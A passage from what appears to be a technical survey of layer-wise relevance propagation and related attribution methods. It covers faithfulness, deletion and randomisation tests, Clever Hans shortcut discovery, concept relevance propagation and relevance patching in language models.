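On images without patches, the double penalty raised the accuracy from 0.77 to 0.81, the same as for a network trained on unbiased images. This improvement is modest, given that the results varied by about 0.03 between runs. The last column, for malignant lesions with a patch, provides stronger evidence. After the standard remedy, the network recognised only 17% of these lesions, because it still treated the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. The double penalty raised this to 43%, but much of the bias remained. When only half of the benign training images had patches, the accuracy in the last column rose from 0.46 to 0.64, but only from 0.56 to 0.60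 on a vision transformer.

These penalties also used Integrated Gradients. A penalty based on LRP might work the same way, but rules that suppress negative scores would be a poor choice, because the network's use of a feature's absence appears as a negative score for "malignant" on benign images.

### Choosing which unknown value to obtain

A value can also be missing because nobody has measured it yet, as when a doctor has to decide which test to order next. *Cost-Sensitive Feature-Value Acquisition Using Feature Relevance* (Kärkkäinen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) uses relevance to make this choice. The method replaces every unknown value with its average in the training data, runs the network and propagates the prediction back with the deep Taylor rules. It then divides the absolute relevance of each unknown feature by the cost of measuring it, obtains the value of the feature with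 the highest ratio, and repeats the process. A laboratory test that costs 100 must have more than 20 times the relevance of a question that costs 5 to be chosen first. A slower version propagates a starting value of 1 from each class in turn and picks the feature with the highest ratio over all classes.

They tested both versions on predicting diabetes and heart disease from survey data and on ranking search results. For diabetes, the two versions performed almost identically, improving quickly and reaching high final accuracy. In the other two tests, the slower version reached good results at lower cost. A rival method that chose features by sensitivity began about as well as the better of the two versions on both medical tasks, but levelled off at lower accuracy.

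To find values that matter, the method takes the absolute relevance, which doesn't show whether a value would raise or lower the output. The relevance is also computed for the average that replaces the unknown value. Suppose two unknown features both have a weight of 3, and one is present in 20% of people and the other in 95%. Their averages contribute 0.6 and 2.85, so the method ranks the common feature higher. But that feature is almost certainly present, so measuring it will usually change the prediction by only 0.15. The rare feature is more uncertain: the standard deviation of its contribution is 1.2, compared with 0.65 for the common one. The good results show that relevance is a useful guide on these datasets, but it doesn't measure how much one would learn from a feature's value.

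### From negative scores to an experiment

To use LRP to find out what would raise an output, one can proceed as follows:

1. Start from the output that should rise. If the aim is to overtake a particular rival, start from the difference between the two logits. Use LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the output layer, so that a negative starting value doesn't reverse the signs.
2. List the features with negative scores, and check what value each one has and what value the rule compares it with.
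3. If the feature is present, the change to try is removing it. If it is absent and the coding represents absence by a number other than zero, the change to try is inserting it.
4. Look separately for features that the scores can't show. Candidates include features that have positive relevance for the same output on other inputs, and features that would activate a unit with a large positive weight to the output.
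5. Make each change, run the network again and measure the output.

In the three-feature example coded with −1 and 1, the list contains b and c. Inserting b alone raises the output from 3 to 6, removing c alone raises it from 3 to 5, and doing both raises it to 8. In a linear model, the separate effects always add up like this.

Adding several missing features together can have an effect that adding each one separately doesn't reveal, so it helps to also test changes in combination. If a helpful unit computes ReLU(b + d − 1.5) and both b and d are absent, inserting either one alone does nothing, but inserting both switches the unit on.

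## Testing whether the scores describe the network

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the network arrived at its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge will believe it shows how the model reached its prediction.

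Conservation doesn't make scores faithful, because it fixes only their total. In the two-input example network, LRP-0 gave the inputs scores of 0 and 5, while the z+ rule gave them 1.67 and 3.33. Both pairs sum to 5, so we can't tell from the total which pair describes the network.

Looking at the heatmaps can't show whether the scores describe the network. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and wouldn't need one. They also expect every method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation simplifies the computation. They recommend measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, rather than collecting counterexamples.

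*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness by two conditions. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone alters the input in specified ways, and the model's training must have covered inputs altered in those ways. Deletion tests check the first condition, but they usually don't meet the second because the model wasn't trained on inputs with parts deleted.

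### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes features in order of relevance. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall quickly when the highest-scoring features are removed first. Bach and colleagues ran an early version by reversing pixels in handwritten digits, and Samek and colleagues extended it to colour photographs in 2016. They ranked regions of 9 × 9 pixels by relevance and replaced them one after another with random colours. The first 100 replacements covered 15.7% of the picture. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of randomness.

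Their measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), is the average drop in the class score f over the whole process:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ (f(x⁰) − f(xᵏ)), with k running from 0 to L.

Here x⁰ is the original image, xᵏ is the image after k replacements, and L is the number of replacements. Suppose that replacing three regions one at a time lowers a score from 10 to 6, 4 and then 3. The drops from 10 are 0, 4, 6 and 7, so the AOPC is their average, 4.25. If the same regions are replaced in the opposite order and the score falls to 9, 7 and then 3, the AOPC is 2.75.

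LRP-ε and LRP-αβ with α = 2 both had a larger AOPC than sensitivity maps on all three collections. They also outperformed deconvolution, an older method that sends a signal back through the network's filters and drops negative values at every ReLU. LRP-ε did slightly better than LRP-αβ. The comparison did not include gradient × input, which LRP-ε closely resembles when ε is small. Much of LRP-ε's lead over sensitivity maps may therefore come from multiplying by the input.

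Alexander Binder, Leander Weber and colleagues made the missing comparison in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They tested three newer networks on 1,000 ImageNet images, replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with a blurred copy. Several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. So did Guided Backprop, although other tests suggest it poorly reflects what a network has learned.

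The main weakness of deletion tests is that a photograph with squares of coloured noise looks like nothing in the training data. The score may fall because the squares cover evidence the network was using, or because the network handles such unfamiliar images poorly. Sarpong and Commey trace implausible explanations from methods such as LIME to the same kind of unfamiliar input. Samek and colleagues chose random colours so that the test would treat all regions alike and make no assumptions about what pictures look like. Blurring produces less extreme images because it keeps the colours and removes only the texture. But Binder, Weber and colleagues acknowledge that each way of removing information gives different results.

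Another remedy is to retrain the network on the altered images, so that they are familiar to it. Sixt and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did worse than random scores in one such test, called ROAR. But a retrained network can learn to use evidence that the original network ignored. The test then measures how much information the removed pixels held about the class rather than how the original network used them.

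Language models raise the same problem. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) deletes the highest-scoring tokens in one test. In another, it keeps only those tokens, sets the rest to zero, and checks whether the probability of the model's answer stays about the same. The few isolated tokens left in the second test are even less like ordinary text than a sentence with gaps.

Different measures of faithfulness can also rank different methods as best. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes rating each measure by how often it gives the more faithful of two explanations the better score. The paper acknowledges that this is circular, because nobody can be sure which explanation is more faithful without an agreed measure of faithfulness.

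### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test compares the scores with evidence researchers identified beforehand. The bounding-box test of composites is one example. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) used subject-verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because of "keys", although the nearer noun is singular. If a model chooses "are" over "is", most of the relevance should fall on "keys".

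The researchers collected about 28,500 sentences from Wikipedia. In each one, one to four nouns of the opposite number stand between the subject and the verb, so a model that relied on the nearest noun would choose the wrong verb form. The models chose correctly 92% to 97% of the time, and the comparison covers only these correct choices. For each sentence, they explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. BERT saw the whole sentence with the verb masked, while GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 saw only the words before the verb.

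The test compared AttnLRP and conservative propagation with gradient × input, the size of the gradient, and ALTI-Logit. ALTI-Logit divides the logit among the outputs of the model's layers and traces the part from attention back to the tokens, holding the attention weights constant. It does not trace the output of the feed-forward layers further back, and it has no version for BERT.

The first table shows how often part of the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

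| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 1B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 64.1% | 70.5% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| Conservative propagation | 68.8% | 56.0% | 73.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7% | 88.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| Gradient | 77.5% | 55.5% | 59.2% | 57.9% | 28.3% | 27.5% |
| Gradient × input | 29.2% | 21.2% | 26.2% | 32.1% | 36.5% | 37.7% |
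| Random | 8.0% | 8.0% | 27.7% | 27.7% | 24.1% | 24.1% |

The second table shows how much of the positive relevance fell on the subject.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 1B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 26.0% | 22.4% | 31.8% | 35.1% | 38.7% | 36.4% |
| Conservative propagation | 20.8% | 18.7% | 36.7% | 40.7% | 22.1% | 24.1% |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 34.2% | 40.2% | 28.8% | 26.6% |
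| Gradient | 24.5% | 17.7% | 25.5% | 26.5% | 15.1% | 14.3% |
| Gradient × input | 9.5% | 7.7% | 15.2% | 19.8% | 18.3% | 19.2% |
| Random | 4.0% | 4.0% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 12.7% | 12.7% |

AttnLRP led by a wide margin on both Llama models. On GPT-2, it trailed conservative propagation on both measures. ALTI-Logit found the subject most often on GPT-2, but conservative propagation put slightly more of its relevance on the subject. On the smaller BERT model, the plain gradient found the subject as often as AttnLRP did. The gradient also scored slightly higher (0.718 against 0.705) on a third measure, which uses the rank of the highest-scoring subject token.

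Arras and colleagues cannot yet explain why the best method depends on the model family. Llama's multiplicative gates can't be the whole reason, because AttnLRP still beat conservative propagation on BERT, which has no such gates. The BERT result also differs from the comparison on short film-review sentences, where conservative propagation agreed with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did.

Gradient × input did no better than random scores on the smaller GPT-2 model and only a little better on the larger one. Both LRP methods can be computed as gradient × input with some quantities held constant, so their better results must come from how they treat attention, normalisation and activation functions.

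A fourth measure checked the sign of each score, counting it as correct if a subject token had positive relevance or any other token had zero or negative relevance. Random scores were correct half of the time, but the two LRP methods were correct only 23% to 45% of the time. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure is based on a false assumption. A word like "many" or "these" can also support a plural verb, so its positive score need not be a mistake.

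A known-answer test is reliable only if its answers are correct. An earlier benchmark treated the first subject in each sentence as the correct answer, even if it belonged to another verb. Arras and colleagues instead took their answers from an automatic parser, which also makes mistakes. For ALTI-Logit on the smaller GPT-2 model, they reported a score of 0.81 on the rank measure, compared with about 0.60 on the earlier benchmark.

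Jacovi and Goldberg object to human answers because these answers show what a model should use rather than what it does use. The misleading nouns weaken this objection but don't remove it. For instance, about two thirds of the verbs are plural, so a model could get some sentences right just by favouring plurals.

Researchers who simulate data know which relationships it contains, but not which of them a model has learned. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, simulated cells with 128 genes and specified which genes regulate which. They trained a model to predict the effect of altering one gene and compared its relevance scores with the true links. The model's average error over all genes was larger than that of predicting the mean of the altered cells (0.855 against 0.606), so if relevance misses a link, the model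 may not have learned it. They also ran the comparison on models with random weights to find out how much agreement the architecture produces by itself.

### Randomisation tests

If scores describe what a network has learned, they should change when random weights replace its trained ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the output layer, then the layer below as well, and so on down to the input, comparing each new map with the original. They also randomised single layers and, in a separate test, trained networks on shuffled labels.

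Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Guided Backprop maps hardly changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without a trained network.

The results for gradient × input depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the scores. With signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With absolute values it stayed high, and a person could still make out a bird in the map after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers. The outline comes from multiplying by the input, so a recognisable object in an LRP-0 map is weak evidence that the network has learned anything about that object.

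Sixt and colleagues tested the z+ rule and LRP-αβ, which Adebayo and colleagues had not, on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They found that the maps stayed almost the same even when some of the convolutional layers had random weights. They also explained a random class instead of the correct one, and the maps were again nearly identical.

### Why positive-only rules lose the class

Sixt and colleagues' explanation is that the z+ rule mixes relevance at every layer and never separates it again. For example, in a network with two units in each layer, the z+ rule might pass 2/3 of each unit's relevance to the unit directly below it and 1/3 to the other one. The relevance for class A starts entirely on the first unit, and the relevance for class B starts entirely on the second.

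| Layers passed | Class A | Class B | Difference at the first unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 5/9 and 4/9 | 4/9 and 5/9 | 1/9 |
| 3 | 14/27 and 13/27 | 13/27 and 14/27 | 1/27 |
| 4 | 41/81 and 40/81 | 40/81 and 41/81 | 1/81 |

The difference shrinks threefold in each layer, and after four layers the two classes have practically the same map. Sixt and colleagues proved this more generally. The shares in each layer form a matrix without negative entries, and the z+ rule multiplies these matrices together. Under mild conditions, the product approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into the same map, apart from its scale and possibly its sign. The weights near the output, which distinguish between classes, then have almost no influence on which pixels stand out.

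The proof requires that units share inputs. In a convolutional layer, units in distant parts of the image share no inputs, so their relevance mixes more slowly than in a dense layer.

Negative shares can prevent the convergence. Suppose each unit passes 2 times its relevance to the unit directly below it and −1 times its relevance to the other unit in that layer. The shares still add up to 1, but the difference between the classes triples in each layer, so after four layers it is 81 times as large. The negative shares that make LRP-0 maps noisy therefore also preserve the difference between classes.

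To measure convergence without changing any weights, Sixt and colleagues placed two random sets of relevance scores in an upper layer, passed both down through the trained network and calculated the cosine similarity of the resulting maps. A similarity of 1 means that the maps differ only in scale. Nearly all the methods reached at least 0.99, including the z+ rule and LRP-αβ with α = 2. LRP-αβ with α = 5 converged less strongly on VGG-16, but its maps are rather noisy.

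LRP-0 did not converge, and neither did DeepLIFT, a related method that propagates differences from a reference input. The proof also doesn't apply to LRP-ε, because it keeps the negative shares, or to the rules used for language models. LRP-γ keeps some negative shares, so the proof doesn't cover it either, but with a very large γ it should behave much like the z+ rule.

Composites solve only part of the problem, because LRP-0 prevents convergence in their dense layers, but convergence begins as soon as LRP-αβ is applied in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, changing the class being explained could still make whole areas of the map stronger or weaker, but could not bring out different details within an area. This is consistent with the good bounding-box results, which depend on finding the right area. On ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer, the composites converged over the whole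 image.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes reading such maps as pictures of the input information that a network uses, rather than as scores for each part of the input. A map read this way could be informative without showing how much each pixel contributed.

### The reply to randomisation tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues noticed that LRP and Guided Backprop did badly in randomisation tests but well in deletion tests. They argue that much of this gap comes from flaws in the randomisation test, including how it measures change. The test usually compares two maps using SSIM, which depends on how strongly they vary together. Two maps of pure noise are unrelated, so their similarity is low and the test rates them highly, although neither explains anything. A method can therefore do well because its maps are noisy, and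 the gradients of deep ReLU networks are known to resemble noise.

Their other objection is that randomising the top of a network leaves the bottom intact. If the trained lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the output whatever the upper layers do, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after the randomisation. Binder, Weber and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and found that the surface of a lake and an area of grass stayed irrelevant. When they randomised a single convolutional layer in ResNet-34, the logits remained clearly correlated with the original ones because the skip connection still carried the old signal.

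Strongly active units also tend to stay important when the weights are random. Suppose a unit receives input from two equally large groups of units, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By a theorem, the probability that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3%.

They conclude that the test can show whether a method responds to the weights at all, but cannot rank methods that do respond. The fact that gradient maps change more is therefore not a good reason by itself to prefer gradients to LRP. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, add that the result depends on the task. When they used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, even Guided Backprop highlighted the correct object and gave a visibly different map for a random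 network.

The reply does not refute the convergence argument. Sixt and colleagues did not randomise any weights when they explained a cat and a dog in the same trained network, or when they started from random relevance. Shared lower layers can explain why two such maps have the same blank areas, but not why they would be nearly identical elsewhere. For the z+ rule, the proof and these measurements are stronger evidence than the randomisation test.

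### Relevance as a two-player game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes gradients and LRP-αβ as outcomes of games on the network. It builds on a proof by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos that the output of a ReLU network equals the value of a two-player game. In this game, a piece starts at the output and moves back towards the input, one layer at a time. At each unit, the current player chooses to stop or continue, and the turn passes to the opponent when the piece moves along a negative weight.

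In the game for gradients, the sizes of the weights determine where the piece goes next. In the game for LRP-αβ, the players choose, and a bonus for unpredictability makes the best strategy a random one. Among the positive contributions to a unit, the player picks input i with a probability proportional to

(zᵢ⁺)^(1/τ),

and the same applies to the sizes of the negative contributions. The temperature τ controls how random the choice is. With contributions of 6 and 3 and τ = 1, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, exactly the shares under LRP-αβ. With τ = 0.5, they become 0.8 and 0.2. A pixel's relevance is the output multiplied by the difference between the weighted visits on the first player's turns and those on the opponent's.

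In this game, the α and β of LRP-αβ weight the moves through positive and negative contributions. The z+ rule ignores negative contributions, so the opponent never gets a turn and the game becomes a random walk by one player. Adding a stabiliser ε to each denominator gives the player an extra chance to stop. With ε = 0.5, the player stops a third of the time at a unit whose positive contributions add up to 1, but only about 5% of the time if they add up to 10.

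Deep Taylor decomposition had justified the z+ rule but not the general form of LRP-αβ, which the game covers. But the game does not show which α to choose. The researchers note that other games could describe the same network, much as the Taylor expansion allowed many root points.

The game also helps show what randomisation tests detect. The researchers compared the probabilities of whole paths through the network before and after randomisation. These probabilities changed sharply as soon as the first layer was randomised, but the maps could stay similar. On a vision transformer with entirely random weights, the LRP-αβ map still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the original map, ignoring signs. LRP-ε kept a correlation of 0.34 on VGG-16, so maps can stay similar for reasons other than convergence.

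The two-unit example shows how this can happen. Every path for class A starts at the first unit and every path for class B at the second, so the classes have no path in common. Yet the paths end at the two inputs in almost equal proportions. The calculation depends on the class, but a reader can't see this from the heatmap alone because it adds up the paths at each pixel.

The researchers derived new versions of LRP-αβ by changing the rules of the game. They tuned each method on 50 ImageNet images and tested it on 565 others that had exact object outlines. The table shows results for the vision transformer. Each method uses the settings that located objects best, except LRP-αβ, whose settings are fixed. The deletion score measures how much of the output remains while the test removes the first 20% of the image, so lower is better. The last column shows how much a map changes when the input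 changes slightly.

| Method | Relevance on the object | Deletion score | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version, τ = 0.4 | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2 | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |

The new version put the most relevance on the object but did worse in the deletion test than all the established LRP rules. Tuning it for deletion instead improved its score to 6.78, but LRP-γ and AttnLRP still did better. The new version also located objects best on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, while an existing LRP rule did best in the deletion test.

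A low τ concentrates relevance on the strongest paths, and therefore on a few patches of the object. The researchers point out that this can remove evidence outside the object that the network used. Removing it would raise the map's score on a bounding-box test but make the map less faithful to the network.

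## What relevance scores have been used to find

LRP's best-known discovery is a fault in an image classifier that accuracy tests had missed. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared how a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier classified the Pascal VOC photographs. A Fisher vector classifier is an older type that feeds statistics about small image patches into a linear model. Both recognised horses well, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5%.

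In the heatmaps for one horse photograph, the neural network's relevance lay on the horse and its rider, while most of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay on a small copyright tag in the bottom left corner. The researchers then found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection.

To confirm the finding, they edited the photographs. When they removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. The heatmap led them to try these edits, and the edits proved that the tag mattered. The same classifier recognised boats largely by the water under them, and it classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

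### Sorting many heatmaps at once

Finding a shortcut this way depends on someone looking at the right heatmap. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which computes heatmaps for all images in a class, shrinks them to a common size and groups similar ones by spectral clustering. Spectral clustering uses the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between the heatmaps, and a large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests well-separated groups.

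SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse images. In one, the relevance lay on a horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition. The other two were portrait-format and landscape-format pictures with the copyright tag.

SpRAy also showed that the neural network, which had seemed to classify horses soundly, used a shortcut to recognise aeroplanes. The network took square inputs, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. The padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they earlier inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

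SpRAy groups heatmaps by where the relevance lies, so a person still has to decide whether a group reflects a shortcut. If a mark appears in a different place in each picture, the heatmaps that highlight it may not form a group. The method also would not find a bias that works through a feature's absence if the heatmaps come only from images that lack the feature.

The same researchers used LRP on networks that play Atari games. In Pinball, the heatmaps of a high-scoring network did not highlight the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the table so that the ball kept passing over a scoring switch. Such nudging would trigger the tilt mechanism on a real pinball machine.

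Relevance per pixel was measured on different objects in Breakout, a game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, as six networks learned to play. The ball became important first and the paddle a few rounds of training later. After about 40 rounds, relevance began to move to the sides of the wall, where the networks were learning to dig a tunnel. Sensitivity maps did not respond to the tunnel.

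### Ranking hidden units

LRP passes relevance back to the input through the hidden layers, so it gives every hidden unit a score too. In the two-input example network, these scores were 6 for h₁ and −1 for h₂. LXT describes hidden-unit scores as a by-product of explaining a language model's output.

A user who only wants to rank hidden units can stop the backward pass before it reaches the input. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) did this to score attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. *CRANE* (2026) added up each neuron's relevance over all tokens to look for neurons that a multilingual model needs for a particular language.

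Ranking channels by relevance can give very different results from ranking them by activation. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) examined four channels of an image network that all responded to buttons or keys. For a picture of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth channel was active on the remote control but had no relevance there. It mattered for typewriter keyboards.

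### Concept relevance propagation

A ranking of channels doesn't show where in the image each one found its evidence. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), the method that Achtibat and colleagues introduced, answers this by setting the relevance of all other channels in the layer to zero and continuing the backward pass from there. In the two-input example, it gives these results under LRP-0:

| Relevance passes through | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
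|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ only | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| h₂ only | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The ordinary map is the sum of the separate maps, so it hides the two cancelling effects of x₁. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applied CRP to a network that takes DNA as input and has an output for each cell type. One can start from different outputs to compare which parts of the DNA feed the same unit for different cell types.

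To find out what a channel detects, researchers usually look at the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead choose the images on which it has the most relevance for a class. They used this method on a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it. The images that most activated the relevant channels suggested that these channels detected white strokes, while the images on which the channels were most relevant suggested, more specifically, that the network used them to recognise writing.

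They then switched off the 20 channels with the most relevance in the watermark area, one after another. The network became less confident but could still recognise the safe, so the watermark helped but wasn't essential. One of the channels also had high relevance for classes such as "whistle", "mop" and "can opener", whose photographs contained similar watermarks. But the network used the same channel for a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so removing it to stop the network relying on watermarks could harm legitimate predictions.

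Achtibat and colleagues trained one classifier that relied on a black border around an image and one that didn't. In a user study, people then had to judge from an explanation whether the border had influenced a prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

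CRP also did significantly better than ordinary LRP heatmaps, but participants rated it the least clear of the methods. Those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, although they did little better than guessing. The study tested a single, simple artefact that participants already knew about. Discovering an unknown artefact is harder.

### Switching neurons on and off in a language model

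In the AttnLRP paper, Achtibat and colleagues ranked the feed-forward neurons of Phi-1.5, a small language model, by relevance. Given the words "The ice bear lives in the", the model predicted "Arctic", and one neuron in layer 17 ranked highly. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most were about cold temperatures. Its outgoing weights raised the logits of words for cold places, winter sports and animals of cold regions.

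For a prompt about children and sugar, the neuron that stood out was instead one in layer 18 whose weights favoured words about sweets. The researchers switched off the "cold" neuron, strongly amplified the "sweets" neuron and gave the model a prompt about ice bears again. The model now placed the bears among the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". When a third neuron, associated with dryness and sand, was amplified, the model wrote "desert".

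The experiment is good evidence that these neurons encode the topics, but weaker evidence that relevance correctly ranked the causes of "Arctic", because the "sweets" neuron came from another prompt. Strongly amplifying a neuron can push the output towards its topic even if the neuron did not contribute to the original prediction.

### Relevance patching

Activation patching is a more systematic way to measure what a component of a language model does. It uses two prompts that differ in one respect. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt, replaces the activation of one component n with its value from the other prompt, and measures the change in an output score L:

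effect of n = L(with n replaced) − L(original).

This has to be repeated for every component, which is expensive in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the gradient:

effect of n ≈ (n_patch − n_original) · ∂L/∂n.

*RelP*, short for relevance patching, keeps this formula but replaces the gradient. LRP expresses the relevance of a component as its activation times a propagation coefficient, R = n · ρ, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use that coefficient instead:

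effect of n ≈ (n_patch − n_original) · ρ.

In a ReLU network without biases, ρ under LRP-0 is the gradient, so the two estimates would be the same. They differ in language models because LRP uses special rules for normalisation, smooth activation functions and multiplicative gates.

The earlier normalisation example shows why this helps. Activations of 7 and 1 have a root mean square of 5, so the first output is 1.4. If patching replaces the 7 with −1, the root mean square falls to 1 and the output becomes −1, a change of −2.4. The gradient was 0.004, so attribution patching predicts a change of only −0.03. Holding the denominator constant gives a coefficient of 0.2 and a predicted change of −1.6, which is still too small but much closer to the actual change.

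Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both estimates on 100 pairs of prompts and eight models. A typical prompt names two people, describes one of them giving something, and stops before the recipient's name. The other prompt in the pair swaps the two people's roles. The output score is the difference between the two names' logits.

The table gives the correlation of each estimate with true activation patching. AtP stands for attribution patching. The residual stream is the running total to which every attention and feed-forward layer adds its output.

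| Model | Feed-forward, AtP | RelP | Attention, AtP | RelP | Residual stream, AtP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
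| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

The most striking improvement was in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. For attention outputs, RelP was only slightly better than attribution patching in most models, because attribution patching already worked well, and it was slightly worse on GPT-2 Small. The researchers used no special rule for attention in this test and suggest that a better choice of rules might help.

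The results on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, are the main reason for caution. RelP improved on attribution patching there too, but its correlations were only between 0.55 and 0.62. A result from one model isn't enough to tell whether size is the cause. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so RelP could rank the components well and still misjudge how large their effects are.

### Finding circuits

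A circuit is a small set of components that accounts for a particular behaviour. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP to find the circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They applied it to features from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express a layer's activations as many features, few of them active at once. They kept the highest-scoring features, fixed everything else at its average value and measured how much of the behaviour remained. About 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas with the same procedure it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. RelP's circuits were about as good as those from Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps for each estimate.

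The large number of neurons may reflect the procedure more than the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 feed-forward neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard agreement benchmark. The two counts are not directly comparable, because controlling a behaviour is a different test from reproducing it with everything else averaged out.

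*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) used RelP to shortlist neurons before testing them causally. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, all 18 neurons of the final circuit ranked in the top 35 under both RelP and Integrated Gradients, and the two methods shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. Because the candidates came from RelP, this result can't show whether RelP left any relevant neurons off the shortlist.

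### Reading intermediate concepts

When a language model completes "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", it presumably has to work out "Mars" before producing "red". The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is meant to read such intermediate concepts from a hidden layer. It replaces all later layers with a single linear map, the average gradient over many texts and positions, and then uses the model's output weights to turn the result into a ranked list of words. In early layers, these lists often consist of meaningless fragments.

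The R-lens, introduced in 2026, changes only the backward pass that produces the map. It uses RelP's rules for normalisation, smooth activation functions and multiplicative gates, and keeps the ordinary gradient for attention. In mixture-of-experts models, which route tokens through different subnetworks, it also holds the routing weights constant.

The R-lens's developers counted how often the expected concept was among each lens's top ten words, using two-step questions, foreign-language prompts, misspellings, rhymes and passages that hint at an unnamed idea. The R-lens did not improve on the J-lens for the smallest ordinary model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model. It did better on all the others, and its lead grew with model size, reaching its largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. In a question about the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared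 at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens.

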